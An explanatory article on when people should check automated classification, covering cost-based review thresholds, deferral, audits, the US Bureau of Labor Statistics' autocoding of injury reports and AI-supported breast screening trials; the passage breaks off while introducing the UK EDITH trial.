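# Human checking of automated classification, clustering and anomaly detection: which tasks remain with people and why

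## What it means to check a machine's output, and when a check pays

In human checking of automated output, people examine, confirm or correct some of the decisions that software makes about individual items, such as insurance claims, X-rays, bank transfers, photographs or envelopes. Software processes these items faster and more cheaply than clerks can, but it makes mistakes, so organisations that rely on it commonly pay people to review part of its output. How much people should review, and which items, depends on the kind of task, how serious a mistake would be and how good the reviewers are at finding mistakes.

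In classification, software assigns each item to one of a set of categories fixed in advance. For example, an email program files every message under "inbox" or "spam". Its errors are easy to define because each message has a correct category, called the ground truth, that can be compared with the program's choice. A genuine message in the spam folder is a false positive, and a spam message in the inbox is a false negative.

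Clustering begins without categories. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues, 2026) describes it as grouping data points by similarity. A phone does this when it gathers photographs of the same face into one album before its owner has named anyone. It may mistakenly split one person's photographs between two albums or put two sisters in the same one. Ground truth exists here only because the owner knows who is in the pictures and wants them sorted by person. A shop that clusters its customers by what they buy has no list of correct groups, so whoever checks the result has to judge whether the groups serve the shop's purpose.

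Anomaly detection flags items that differ from the usual pattern, as when a bank's software texts a customer after a card purchase in a country where the customer has never shopped. The purchase is unusual, but it may not be fraudulent, since the customer may be on holiday. The bank is looking for theft, so it counts an alert about an honest purchase as a false positive, and it counts a thief's unflagged purchase near the victim's home as a false negative. Detection is harder when fraud is rare. Suppose one purchase in a thousand is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the frauds while wrongly flagging 1% of honest purchases. Among 100,000 purchases, it flags 90 frauds and 999 honest ones. Its precision, the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, is about 8%.

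### Scores, calibration and thresholds

Much of this software attaches a confidence score to each output, the model's estimate of how likely the output is to be right. Scores are calibrated when they match observed accuracy. For example, if a model is calibrated, 95% of the items with a score of 0.95 belong to the category (Muric and Minton, 2026, *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*).

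An organisation then picks a threshold, the score at which an item goes to a person instead of being handled automatically, or becomes an alert. Muric and Minton set two thresholds for yes-or-no questions. Items scoring below the lower one get an automatic "no", items above the upper one get an automatic "yes", and people review those in between. If the budget allows only a fixed number of reviews, and both kinds of error are equally serious, people should review the items nearest 0.5, because an automatic answer there is wrong almost half the time, compared with one time in twenty at 0.95. Some organisations instead judge a system by its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of true cases found. This moves the range that people should review, because the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the best F1 score. If the best F1 is 0.8, items scoring 0.4 or more should get a "yes".

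Confidence scores help a manager choose which cases to review only if they separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that is right on 73% of cases and gives every case a score of 0.73 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the manager choose. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how this separation affects the amount of human review needed. They work at Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in such evaluations, and they tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of hospital records. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy without human help, 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% with human help, one needed review of 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%.

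### Where people work

Human checking is most visible in the review queue, which holds the items waiting for a person's decision. Deferral means the model passes an item to a person instead of deciding it.

An audit sample is a random selection of automatic decisions that people check to estimate the system's error rate. Correcting the few errors they find is a by-product.

Someone outside the organisation who has lost a payment or an account can appeal for a person to review the decision, and may provide facts that the software didn't have. But appeals only catch errors that hurt someone who notices them and knows how to complain. For example, a patient with an undetected tumour has no reason to appeal until symptoms appear.

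People also decide, before any item arrives, what the categories are, where to set the thresholds and how much worse one kind of error is than another. If these choices are bad, reviewers cannot fix them by correcting individual items. For example, if a mail program has no folder for newsletters that its user half wants, any folder that the program or the user picks for them will be slightly wrong.

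### The cost of a single check

Whether one item deserves a reviewer's time comes down to a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the chance that the software's label is wrong and L the loss from a wrong label. Without review, the item costs p·L on average. Review costs c, in wages and delay. The reviewer corrects a wrong label with probability d, so an error survives with probability p·(1 − d). The reviewer may also spoil a label that was right, with probability f, and this creates a new error with probability (1 − p)·f. The benefit of the check is the expected loss before it minus the expected loss after it, and review pays when

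p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

or, solving for p, when

p > (c/L + f) / (d + f).

If a wrong label costs $100, a review costs $2, and the reviewer corrects 80% of errors but spoils 1% of correct labels, review is worth its cost when the probability of error is above 0.03/0.81, or 3.7%. If the reviewer corrects only 40% of errors and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to 0.03/0.41, or 7.3%.

Weaker reviewers should therefore see fewer items, although a common instinct is to make up for poor checking with more of it. If an item has a 5% chance of error, the better reviewer saves an average of $4.00 by correcting errors and loses $0.95 by spoiling correct labels, for a net benefit of $3.05 from a $2 check. The weaker reviewer saves only $2.00 and loses the same $0.95, so the organisation pays $2 for $1.05 of benefit. Even if reviews were free (c = 0), the better reviewer would spoil more labels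 than they repaired among items with less than a 1.2% chance of error.

The threshold depends on d, which an organisation has to measure. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong (automation bias), so a manager who assumes that reviewers catch nearly every error will set the threshold too low.

Missed cases and false alarms also seldom cost the same. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) sets the cost of a missed case at ten times that of a false alarm, and includes reviewers' mistakes in the cost of deferral. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a false alarm $10, a "clean" label is worth sending to the better reviewer above once its chance of error passes 2.6%. A "fraud" label is worth sending only above 33%, because a false alarm costs just $10, while a reviewer who mistakenly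 clears a real fraud causes a $100 loss.

### From Chow's reject rule to learning to defer

Engineers met this problem early, when they built machines to read printed characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow derived an optimal rule for when such a machine should set a character aside. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), reprinted in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), works out the rule's consequences. The machine computes the probability of each possible character given the image. If the highest probability is below 1 − t, the machine rejects the item, which goes to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection". When a correct reading costs nothing, t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error.

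For a flawless reviewer (d = 1 and f = 0), the cost rule reduces to p > c/L. With c = $2 and L = $100, the threshold is 2%, well below the 3.7% and 7.3% for fallible reviewers.

Chow also proved that the threshold t is the rate at which errors fall as the machine rejects more items. At a threshold of 2%, sending another hundred items to inspection removes about two errors, and the other ninety-eight labels were already right. Rejecting more items means lowering t, so each reduction in the error rate takes more inspection than the one before. Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from the reject rates alone. An engineer records the share of items the machine rejects at each value of t and integrates t over that curve to get the error rate, without anyone having to find the errors. Chow considered this useful in practice because finding recognition errors usually takes human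 inspection and is extremely costly.

Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and they proposed separate thresholds for different classes. The estimates don't have to be exact, though, as long as they fall on the right side of the threshold, which is 0.8 when the rejection cost is 0.2. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues point out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) that the decision at that cost is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

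A deeper limitation is that Chow's rule depends only on the machine's uncertainty. If the program can't read a smudged character, the clerk may not be able to either, so d may be low on the very items the rule sends for review. Learning to defer is an attempt to deal with this. In the formulations of Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020), a single training process produces both the classifier and the rule for handing items over. According to *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), which treats these formulations as the foundation of the field, the training data contain each item, its correct label and the answer a human expert gave. A model trained this way can keep a doubtful item if experts do even worse on it, and hand over an item it classifies fairly confidently if experts almost never get it wrong. In terms of the cost rule, d and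 f now vary from item to item.

Learning a classifier and a deferral rule together requires many expert answers. Muric and Minton also cite a 2023 proof that finding the best combination of the two is NP-hard, even for simple linear models. Many organisations will do better to start with a plain threshold on the classifier's score, which researchers have found quite effective even for deep neural networks.

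### When reviewers are scarce

Chow's rule and the early work on learning to defer treat the cost of a review as a fixed number. That is reasonable when an organisation buys reviews one at a time from a large pool of casual workers. But a fraud team or a radiology department has a fixed staff, and every item that joins its queue delays the items behind it. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) added this congestion to the theory, and several papers from 2026 extend that work.

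The most basic constraint is that items must reach reviewers more slowly than reviewers can clear them, which Singh and colleagues state as a stability condition. Suppose 10,000 items arrive each day, the threshold sends 5% of them to people, and one reviewer clears 60 a day. Nine reviewers can handle the resulting 500 items, but with eight the backlog grows by 20 items every day.

Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, replace the fixed cost with a "shadow price", the delay that one more item imposes on all the others, which grows with the backlog. In the worked example, a backlog that adds $3 of delay to each $2 review raises the threshold from 3.7% to 7.4%, about the same effect as halving the reviewer's skill. Wang and Rachev prove that the best policy raises its threshold as the queue lengthens. When they also let the model's reliability drift, so that the same score comes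 to mean a higher risk of error, the best policy lowers the threshold and sends more items to people. The two adjustments conflict because a deteriorating model fills the queue just when careful review is most valuable. Retraining the model can take from hours to weeks. If the combination of workload and drift is severe enough, no threshold can both keep errors within the standard and stop the queue from growing without limit.

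Reviewers under pressure also change how they check. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) proposes a model in which each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the last, and review can't catch some errors at all. Missed errors return later to the same team as complaints and corrections. When the queue is long, the rational response in this model is to let more low- and middle-risk items through unchecked and to spend less time on the high-risk ones too.

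Their formula also shows how a system can reduce the average labour per case and still lengthen the average wait. Suppose manual handling takes one hour per case and cases arrive at 0.8 an hour, so that the average wait is two hours. With software, a check takes 12 minutes, but one case in twenty comes back and needs ten hours of repair. Average labour per case falls from 60 minutes to 42, but the average wait rises from 2 hours to about 4.8 because each repair delays the cases behind it. An office that reported only the time spent per case would miss the longer wait.

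These results are mathematical, and they show which way a manager should move a threshold better than they show how far. Several of the models also make favorable assumptions about reviewers. Saketos and colleagues, for instance, assume that experts are always right. They also tested their method on a language model's answers to medical exam questions, with simulated expert capacity. Accounting for the queue didn't help when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it became essential once questions piled up.

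### Errors that never reach the queue

A review queue holds the items a model classified with low confidence. Reviewers do not see its high-confidence errors, so better reviewers would not reduce them. Some of these errors are expected even from a calibrated model. If it accepts a million items at 99% confidence, about 10,000 of the labels will be wrong. Others come from miscalibration, as when a model classifies a new kind of fraud as ordinary spending with high confidence.

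Nobody can detect the problem from the queue's own records. Lykouris and Weng note that people on a content platform review only the posts that the algorithm passes to them, so the resulting data are a skewed sample. Saketos and colleagues describe how this selection can perpetuate errors. When the system accepts an answer, nobody learns whether it was right. If early results make the model look more accurate than it is at some confidence level, the system begins to accept everything at that level, and no more reviews come in to correct the mistake. The paper proposes acting on a deliberately pessimistic estimate of accuracy, which sends more items to experts until enough reviews have come back. Chow's method of computing the error rate from the rejects does not help here, because it assumes the scores are accurate.

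A random audit sample of the decisions that no person saw does help. Suppose reviewers check 300 of them and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding none would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

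At $2 a check, the sample of 300 costs $600. If 1% of 100,000 automatic decisions are wrong, and each error costs $100, the loss is $100,000. The cost rule would have ruled out nearly all of those 300 checks because each item looked too safe on its own to justify one. An audit is still worthwhile because it provides information about the whole set of decisions, including whether the scores used in the cost rule are reliable.

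A method with a low overall error rate can still fail on nearly every item in a rare category. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, which gives each item a set of possible labels and guarantees that the sets contain the true label at a chosen overall rate, here 90%. They used records from Scania trucks, of which 1.7% involved a failure of the air pressure system. With some models, the sets contained the true label for fewer than 1% of the failures, but this barely affected the overall rate because failures were so rare. Calibrating each class separately raised the rate for failures to about 90%. A random audit of 300 such records would include about five failures, too few to support any conclusion about them. An auditor who cares about failures therefore has to sample extra records where failures are more likely and weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

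Auditors' mistakes also raise the limit, because finding no errors in a sample of 300 bounds only the rate of errors they can detect. The limit on the true error rate is about 1.25% if they catch 80% of errors and 2.5% if they catch 40%.

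## Coding workplace injuries at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

Since 2014 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has used a confidence threshold to divide work between software and clerks. In its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, the Bureau asks a sample of employers to describe how their workers got hurt or fell ill. It uses the answers to estimate how common each kind of injury is and which jobs it occurs in. *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) put the 2024 total for private industry at 2.5 million nonfatal cases.

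Employers write their accounts in a few short text fields, which the Bureau must convert to codes before it can count anything. Each account gets up to six codes, covering the worker's occupation, the nature of the injury, the part of the body, the event, the source (the object or substance that did the harm) and any secondary source that contributed. Occupation codes come from the Standard Occupational Classification, and the rest come from a separate system for injuries and illnesses. In *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (2014), Alexander Measure, a Bureau economist who led much of the automation, counted about 800 occupation codes and 1,400 source codes.

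Suppose a school reports that a "maintenance worker" who was mopping the cafeteria slipped in spilled milk, fell to the floor and broke an arm. Most of the codes are easy to assign. The nature of the injury is 111 (fracture), the part of the body is 420 (arm), the event is 422 (fall from slipping) and the source is 6620 (floor), in the numbering that Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) gives for a similar fall. The milk is the secondary source. The occupation is harder to code because the worker may be a janitor (37-2011) or a repairer who was mopping. A coder who can't tell may have to phone the school.

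When people did all the coding by hand, the first round took an estimated 25,000 hours a year for about 300,000 accounts, or five minutes each. Finding and correcting errors took many more hours.

### How the automatic coder works

The Bureau trained a model on accounts its coders had already coded, rather than writing rules such as "if the job title contains 'janitor', assign 37-2011". In the 2011 survey, the 10,325 cases involving janitors and cleaners had more than 2,000 different job titles, and over 80% of the cases had a title containing neither "janitor" nor "cleaner".

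For survey years 2014 to 2017 this was a logistic regression. During training, the model learns a weight for each combination of a code and a feature of the text, such as a word, a pair of adjacent words or a four-letter fragment. To code a new account, it adds up the weights of the features present and gets a score s for each possible code. It then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1:

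P(code k) = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

If the school's account scores 3 for janitor, 2 for repairer and 0 for one other occupation, the probabilities are about 71%, 26% and 4%. The software assigns the most probable code only if its probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, a person would have to code this occupation, but the software could still assign the codes for the fracture and the arm, because each code has its own probability.

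Adding up weights loses most of the information in word order. David Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives the example of "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man". The neural network the Bureau used for survey years 2018 to 2020 processes the words in order, in both directions. It also builds its representation of each word from the letters, which helps with misspellings such as "lansaper" for "landscaper". A single network predicts all six codes, so it can use the connections between them. For example, if the source of an injury is a patient, the worker is probably a nurse or an aide.

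Since survey year 2021, the Bureau has used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Its staff took an open-source model already trained on a large body of general text and trained it further on coded injury accounts.

### Comparisons with human coders

Measure's 2014 paper compared trained coders with a logistic regression on 1,000 cases from the 2011 survey. Three coders worked on each case separately, without seeing the codes already on file. They matched the original occupation code 64.4% of the time, and the model matched it 77.5% of the time. For event codes, the coders matched 47.6% and the model 49.2%. These percentages measure agreement with the original codes, some of which were wrong, and a model that had learned from the same offices' work could score well by reproducing their habits.

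A later test, described in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017), dealt with this by first establishing the correct codes. Three experts in different regions coded each of 1,000 cases from 2011 without consulting each other or the original codes, and experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. Measure compared the resulting codes with the Bureau's original codes and with the output of two models. The error rates were as follows.

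| Code | Original manual process | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 31.7% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Nature | 19.6% | 11.7% | 8.9% |
| Part of body | 15.6% | 11.6% | 8.1% |
| Event | 47.6% | 38.7% | 30.2% |
| Source | 37.2% | 33.3% | 24.2% |
| Secondary source | 20.6% | no model | 15.0% |

On average, the neural network made 39% fewer errors than the manual process. That process included automatic consistency checks and reviews at the state and national levels, but almost half of its event codes were still wrong.

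Many of these errors were wrong codes within the right broad category. When Measure compared only the first two digits of each code, which give that category, the manual error rate for events fell from 47.6% to 17.9%, and the network's fell from 30.2% to 13.3%. Rare codes were difficult for both. The network scored 44.4 out of 100 and the manual process 32.2 on an average of F1 scores that gives every event code equal weight, however few cases it has.

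The right answers were partly a matter of judgment. On average, any two of the experts agreed on only 70.4% of codes. Measure gives the example of a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic", when the classification has separate codes for firefighters and paramedics. Neither better software nor better clerks can remove this kind of ambiguity, because someone would have to change the survey's questions or the categories.

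These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they describe two models that the Bureau has since replaced and clerks' work on cases from 2011. In its *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, the Bureau says the transformer is more accurate but gives no error rate for it.

### Choosing the threshold

The Bureau didn't let the models code everything, even though they made fewer errors overall. Measure's 2019 slides describe how to find the best way to divide the work. Staff try every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the model's code where its probability is above the threshold and the human code everywhere else. They score each combined set against the experts' answers and choose the threshold that gives the best overall quality. Coders who are often wrong can still improve the result, as long as they do better than the model on the accounts that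 fall below the threshold. Unlike the cost rule, this method leaves out the cost of a coder's time.

The US Census Bureau codes more than two million descriptions of people's jobs each year, and in late 2025 it began using a coder built on Llama, an open language model from Meta. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau chose a threshold of 0.82 because it gave an error rate of about 6%, the most allowed for clerks. The share of cases in which software assigned both the industry and the occupation rose from 28% to 52%, which spares the clerks about 500,000 cases a year.

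That 6% is an average over all codes that score above the threshold. If the scores are calibrated, a code that scores just over 0.82 is wrong nearly 18% of the time. Clerks might do better on these borderline cases, unless the same vague answers confuse them too.

### The share coded automatically

The Bureau automated the injury survey's coding gradually. According to Oh, it at first used the logistic regression only to review codes that people had assigned. For survey year 2014, the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. The Bureau's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* gives the shares since then.

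| Survey year | Occupation | Nature | Part | Source | Secondary source | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2015 | 60 | 42 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2016 | 75 | 70 | 68 | 25 | 0 | 14 |
| 2017 | 77 | 70 | 68 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| 2018 | 86 | 94 | 93 | 74 | 0 | 59 |
| 2019 | 90 | 94 | 91 | 71 | 91 | 73 |
| 2020 | 65 | 73 | 70 | 50 | 73 | 66 |
| 2021 | 81 | 95 | 91 | 94 | 93 | 95 |
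| 2022 | 83 | 95 | 95 | 92 | 94 | 93 |
| 2023 | 89 | 72 | 82 | 84 | 79 | 81 |

Across all six codes, the share was about 85% in 2019, 92% in 2021 and 2022, and 81% in 2023.

These percentages understate the remaining human work, because a coder has to read the account even if only one code is missing. In 2022 the software left 17% of occupation codes to people, so at least 17% of accounts needed a person. The share could have been at most 48%, the sum of the shares left to people for all six types of code, if no account was missing more than one code.

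### A new disease and a revised classification

The share fell sharply twice, in 2020 and 2023, and neither fall happened because the software had become worse at its old task.

In survey year 2020, people coded every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" because, as the Bureau explains in *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*, these cases were both new and common. A confidence threshold offers weak protection here, because a model with no COVID cases in its training data might have confidently assigned some other respiratory illness. The keyword rule didn't depend on the model's confidence. It was crude and would also have caught unrelated cases, such as an injury involving a crate of Corona beer, but a false positive takes a coder only a few minutes.

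Because the rule sent whole cases to people, the software's share fell for all six types of code, from an average of 85% to about 66%. The Bureau then added COVID cases to the training data. In 2021 the software assigned 95% of the codes for nature of injury.

The second fall happened because the Bureau adopted a new version of its injury classification for survey year 2023, which made the codes on its old training cases out of date. The slides by Measure and Oh contain the same account of a janitor's fall, but the fracture is coded 111 in 2019 and 124 in 2024. Software can relabel old cases when only a code's number has changed, but when one code has been split in two, somebody would have to reread the account to see which new code applies. The Bureau converted its training data anyway and accepted some known imperfections.

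The table supports this explanation. In 2023, the share of codes assigned automatically fell from 95% to 72% for nature of injury but rose from 83% to 89% for occupation, which belongs to the other classification.

The fall in automatic coding from 92% to 81% more than doubled the share of codes left to people, from 8% to 19%. With 200,000 accounts and six codes each, people had 228,000 codes to assign instead of 96,000. Measure had warned in 2017 that a new classification might force a return to manual coding until the Bureau had enough new examples. The automated share has started to recover, since each year's manual codes become training data for the next. While collecting the 2024 survey, the Bureau reported an average of 84%.

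*Machine learning for coding occupations in the census* describes how France's statistics office, INSEE, gathered its new examples in one campaign. After a revised French occupation classification came out in 2020, INSEE's coders labelled around 100,000 census answers by hand. Two people labelled each answer, and a third decided when they disagreed.

### Who does the remaining work

Most of the coders work for state agencies. For the 2025 survey, 42 states and the District of Columbia planned to take part, with the Bureau's regional offices covering the other eight states. Coders handle cases that fall below the threshold and call employers when an account is too vague. Software checks for impossible combinations of codes, and reviewers in the regional and national offices look for other errors. Measure said in Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019)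 that automation had given staff more time to contact companies and review coded results. A phone call can settle whether the school's maintenance worker is a janitor, which even a better model could not reliably infer from the same few words.

The Bureau also considered showing coders the model's suggestions. This might speed them up, but they might also accept wrong codes without thinking, or distrust good ones. *Note to Reviewer* describes an experiment on this that Robin Kaplan, a research statistician at the Bureau, planned in 2015 with 1,260 online workers. Each would choose job titles for 24 fictional injury cases. Some would see suggestions before answering, others would see them only afterwards, and a control group would see none. Some participants would read that the program was highly accurate, and others that it might make mistakes. In half of the cases, the displayed probabilities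 or ranks would favour a title that looked wrong. The Bureau doesn't appear to have published the results. They would have been only indirect evidence about coders, because the participants lacked coders' training. Kaplan ruled out using real coders partly because there were so few, and partly because a bad early version might permanently discourage them from using suggestions.

Injured workers never see their codes, so nobody outside the Bureau is likely to complain about a wrong one. To catch problems that the threshold misses, Measure's slides recommend holding back a sample of cases and continually reassessing the software. Each case in the sample needs more than one coder, because even experts agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, and a single checker would often reject a correct code.

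It also matters whether the errors are consistent. If coders disagree about how to classify maintenance workers, some of their mistakes cancel out in the totals, but a model that codes them all as janitors inflates the injury count for janitors every year. Gerard (2026), *Federal Statistics Enters the Age of AI — Carefully*, reports that Lynda Laughlin of the Census Bureau told a 2026 meeting on AI in federal statistics that agencies need to know where errors concentrate and how they affect published figures.

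Maintaining the software is a separate job from coding. Data scientists, economists and statisticians in the Bureau's program offices develop its AI tools, according to *Current Scope of AI Implementations at BLS* (Oh, 2024). For the injury survey, this work includes retraining the model on new cases and converting old cases when the classification changes. They depend on the coders for both tasks, because the model can learn to use a new category only from newly coded accounts.

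## Reading mammograms in breast cancer screening

Breast screening programmes now use software scores to decide how many people look at each examination. Mistakes can do more harm here than in coding injury reports, because a missed tumour may grow for years before anyone finds it. Tumours are also rare, and in Britain fewer than 1% of screening images show signs of cancer (Zhang Jiawei, 2026, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, Xinhua).

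Screening uses mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, taken mostly from women without symptoms. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each examination. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a study of Norway's programme, explains that if one or both readers find an examination suspicious, it usually goes to a consensus meeting or an arbitrator. The programme then either recalls the woman for further tests or tells her that her result is normal. At recall, staff take more images and, if necessary, a tissue sample. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

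Two readers still miss some tumours. Germany's programme uses double reading, and *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that it detected about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next scheduled screening. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some appear or become visible only after the examination, so not all of them are reading errors. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), radiologists could have spotted an estimated 20–30% of interval cancers on the previous mammogram. The interval-cancer rate is therefore an imperfect measure of what screening missed, and it takes years to collect. It also leaves out slow-growing tumours that readers miss in one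 round and find in the next.

### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to either AI-supported reading or ordinary double reading.

In the AI group, the commercial program Transpara scored each examination's cancer risk from 1 to 10. As AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains, examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scored 10 went to two. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images for the radiologists. Radiologists decided whom to recall, and doctors made the diagnosis from the tests that followed.

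*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That comes to about 1,100 readings per 1,000 women, 45% fewer than the 2,000 under double reading. The measured reduction in the trial was 44%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines its rates with the counts that ecancer reported.

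| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening found, with interval cancers counted as missed. Specificity is the share of women without cancer who got a normal result. At a specificity of 98.5%, each group had roughly 800 false positives, more than twice the number of cancers found. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, 28.3% of those recalled with AI had cancer, compared with 24.8% of those recalled without it.

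The MASAI trial tested triage and the marks on the images together, so their separate contributions are unknown. A single radiologist with the marks may find more cancers than two without them, or most of the gain may have come from the examinations that scored 10, where two radiologists knew to look closely. A programme that bought only the triage function might not get the same results. The trial also used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

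### What the lower interval-cancer rate means

The observed rate of interval cancers in the trial was 12% lower with AI. Many reports said that AI caused this reduction, but the trial did not establish that.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance, in this case 20%. The interval-cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the double-reading group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial met its standard because the upper end of the interval is below 1.20, but the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference. The double-reading group had 176 interval cancers per 100,000 women, and the results are compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to about 32 more in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper,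 calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant.

Non-inferiority may be enough for a health service short of radiologists. If a method needs 44% fewer readings and is unlikely to be much worse, there is a good case for using it even if it does not reduce interval cancers. Whether an increase of up to 20% in these cancers is tolerable is a value judgment, and a larger trial could have used a stricter margin.

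The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is much stronger. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. The groups were almost the same size and women were assigned to them at random, so both probably started with about the same number of tumours. Most of the 76 extra cancers must therefore be ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, but others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment (overdiagnosis).

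The extra detections also account for most of the rise in sensitivity. With the same 93 interval cancers as the other group, the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 338 out of 431, or 78.4%. Higher sensitivity benefits patients only if the additional cancers were worth finding early.

There is some evidence that the extra cancers found with AI were worth finding. The European panel notes that most were small, invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are a common source of overdiagnosis. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), although this comparison was only descriptive. Later screening rounds should help to settle the question, because if AI found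 tumours early, those rounds should find fewer.

### Why one radiologist stayed

Under MASAI's rules, the software could remove the second reader but never the first. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of past screenings in Norway, helps to explain why. It found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

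Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and double reading finds 60 cancers. If a tenth of the examinations get the top score, those 1,000 contain about 52 of the cancers, or one in 19, and the other 9,000 contain about eight. If a radiologist reading alone would find 80% of those eight, the first reading of the low-score examinations finds 6.4 cancers, or one per 1,400 readings, and the second finds the remaining 1.6, or one per 5,600. At an assumed $10 a reading, each cancer costs about $14,000 to find with the first reading and $56,000 with the second, before counting the cost of false alarms. These figures are rough, since they combine Swedish and Norwegian data with two assumptions, but dropping the second reading clearly saves as much labour as dropping the first would, and misses far fewer cancers.

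Accuracy is also a reason to leave recall decisions to people. Software may flag more areas than radiologists do, and a consensus meeting can dismiss many of these before a woman receives a worrying letter. Diagnosis requires information that a mammogram doesn't contain, especially from a tissue sample. Some images, such as those of women with breast implants, are unsuitable for the software.

It is less clear whether accuracy requires a person to read every low-risk examination. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, two radiologists and AI read each examination, so researchers could compare combinations of readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). Both were non-inferior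 to two radiologists.

Other reasons for keeping a human reader would apply even if the software were as accurate as a radiologist. When a radiologist misses a visible tumour, a hospital or court can ask whether a competent colleague would have seen it. If no radiologist read the mammogram, responsibility may lie with the manufacturer, the hospital or whoever set the software's threshold, and it is harder to say what a competent decision would have been. Regulators also approve medical software for a stated use, and approval as an aid to radiologists doesn't cover using it without them.

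Public trust affects health too, because screening only helps women who attend. If a programme finds six cancers per 1,000 women screened and 10,000 women stay away because no person would look at their images, it will detect 60 fewer cancers. Nobody knows whether many women would stay away for this reason.

Gommers, the first author of the MASAI results, told ecancer that they do not support replacing professionals with AI, since the method still needs at least one radiologist. The trial tested only reading that involved a radiologist, so it doesn't show that reading without one would be worse. Having one radiologist also doesn't guarantee an independent check, because radiologists may defer to the software's marks or lose skill through relying on them.

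### The UK trial

A much larger UK trial, Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), is now under way. The University of Cambridge announced on 23 November 2026 that it had begun in Cambridgeshire. News reports put the number of women at nearly 700,000, while the University of Warwick's *EDITH* page gives a target of 660,000 at 30 screening centres. Public research funders are paying £10 million for the trial.

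EDITH is often described as a test of AI as the second reader, but it also tests triage. According to its official registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial randomly assigns whole clinic days to one of three arrangements:

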